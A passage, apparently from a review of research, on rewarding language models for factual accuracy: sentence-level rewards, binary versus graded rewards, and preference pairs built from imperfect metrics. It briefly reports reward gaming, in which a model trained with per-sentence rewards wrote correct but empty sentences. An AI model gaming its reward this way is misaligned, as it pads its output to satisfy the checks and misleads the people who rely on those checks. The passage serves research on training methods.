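To remedy this, Li and Ng propose rewarding each sentence of the reasoning as well as the final answer. A sentence scores 1 if the evidence entails it, 0 if the evidence is neutral and −1 if it contradicts the sentence. The average is added to the reward for the answer, so a correct answer with sentence scores of 1, 1, 0 and −1 gets 1.25. Training also makes the contradicted sentence less likely even when the answer as a whole did well, which a single reward for the whole text can't do. With this method, which also included training on mathematics, the share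 of truthful answers from Qwen2.5-7B on the TruthfulQA benchmark rose from 38.2% to 58.4%.

Work from 2026 supports rewards for smaller units, but also finds new ways that models can game them. In *GRACE* (2026), rewarding a small Qwen3 model only for its answers improved the answers but lowered the faithfulness of its reasoning from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for each faithful step improved both. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) gives each sentence a reward of 1 or −1 and reports that the model began to write correct sentences that added no information, which required a further penalty. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends partial credit for hard problems, where binary rewards are mostly 0, but only for steps that a program can check independently.

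A binary reward does not distinguish between outputs that pass its cut-off. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the effect in an experiment where models learned to draw boxes around objects in images. The graded reward was the overlap with the correct box, while the binary rewards required an overlap above 0.5 or 0.75. Models trained with binary rewards did as well as the graded version on the easiest test but worse on tests stricter than their own cut-off, because a barely acceptable box had received the same reward as a nearly perfect one. Under the all-or-nothing rule for factual errors, every passing answer is error-free, so the reward misses differences only among failing answers, giving an answer with one error the same reward as an answer with ten.

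### Combining strict and graded signals

Some recent methods keep part of the strictness of a yes-or-no score without requiring a perfect text. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), which trains a model to answer medical questions from evidence, requires each claim to have a minimum level of support from the passages it cites. This prevents well-supported claims from making up for an invented one, which can happen when scores are averaged.

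In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2025) turn graded scores into yes-or-no comparisons. They have a model write two similarly worded summaries of the same text and score both with two automatic measures, one of them SummaC. If the measures give the first summary 0.71 and 0.90 and the second 0.66 and 0.84, the first scores higher on both, and the model learns to prefer it. If the measures disagree, the pair is dropped. Neither summary has to be free of errors, so the training signal isn't sparse. The size of the gap between scores doesn't matter either, which helps when the scores are poorly calibrated. Ye and colleagues report more consistent summaries from models as different as BART and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. However, if both measures miss the same error, the model may learn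 to prefer the worse summary.
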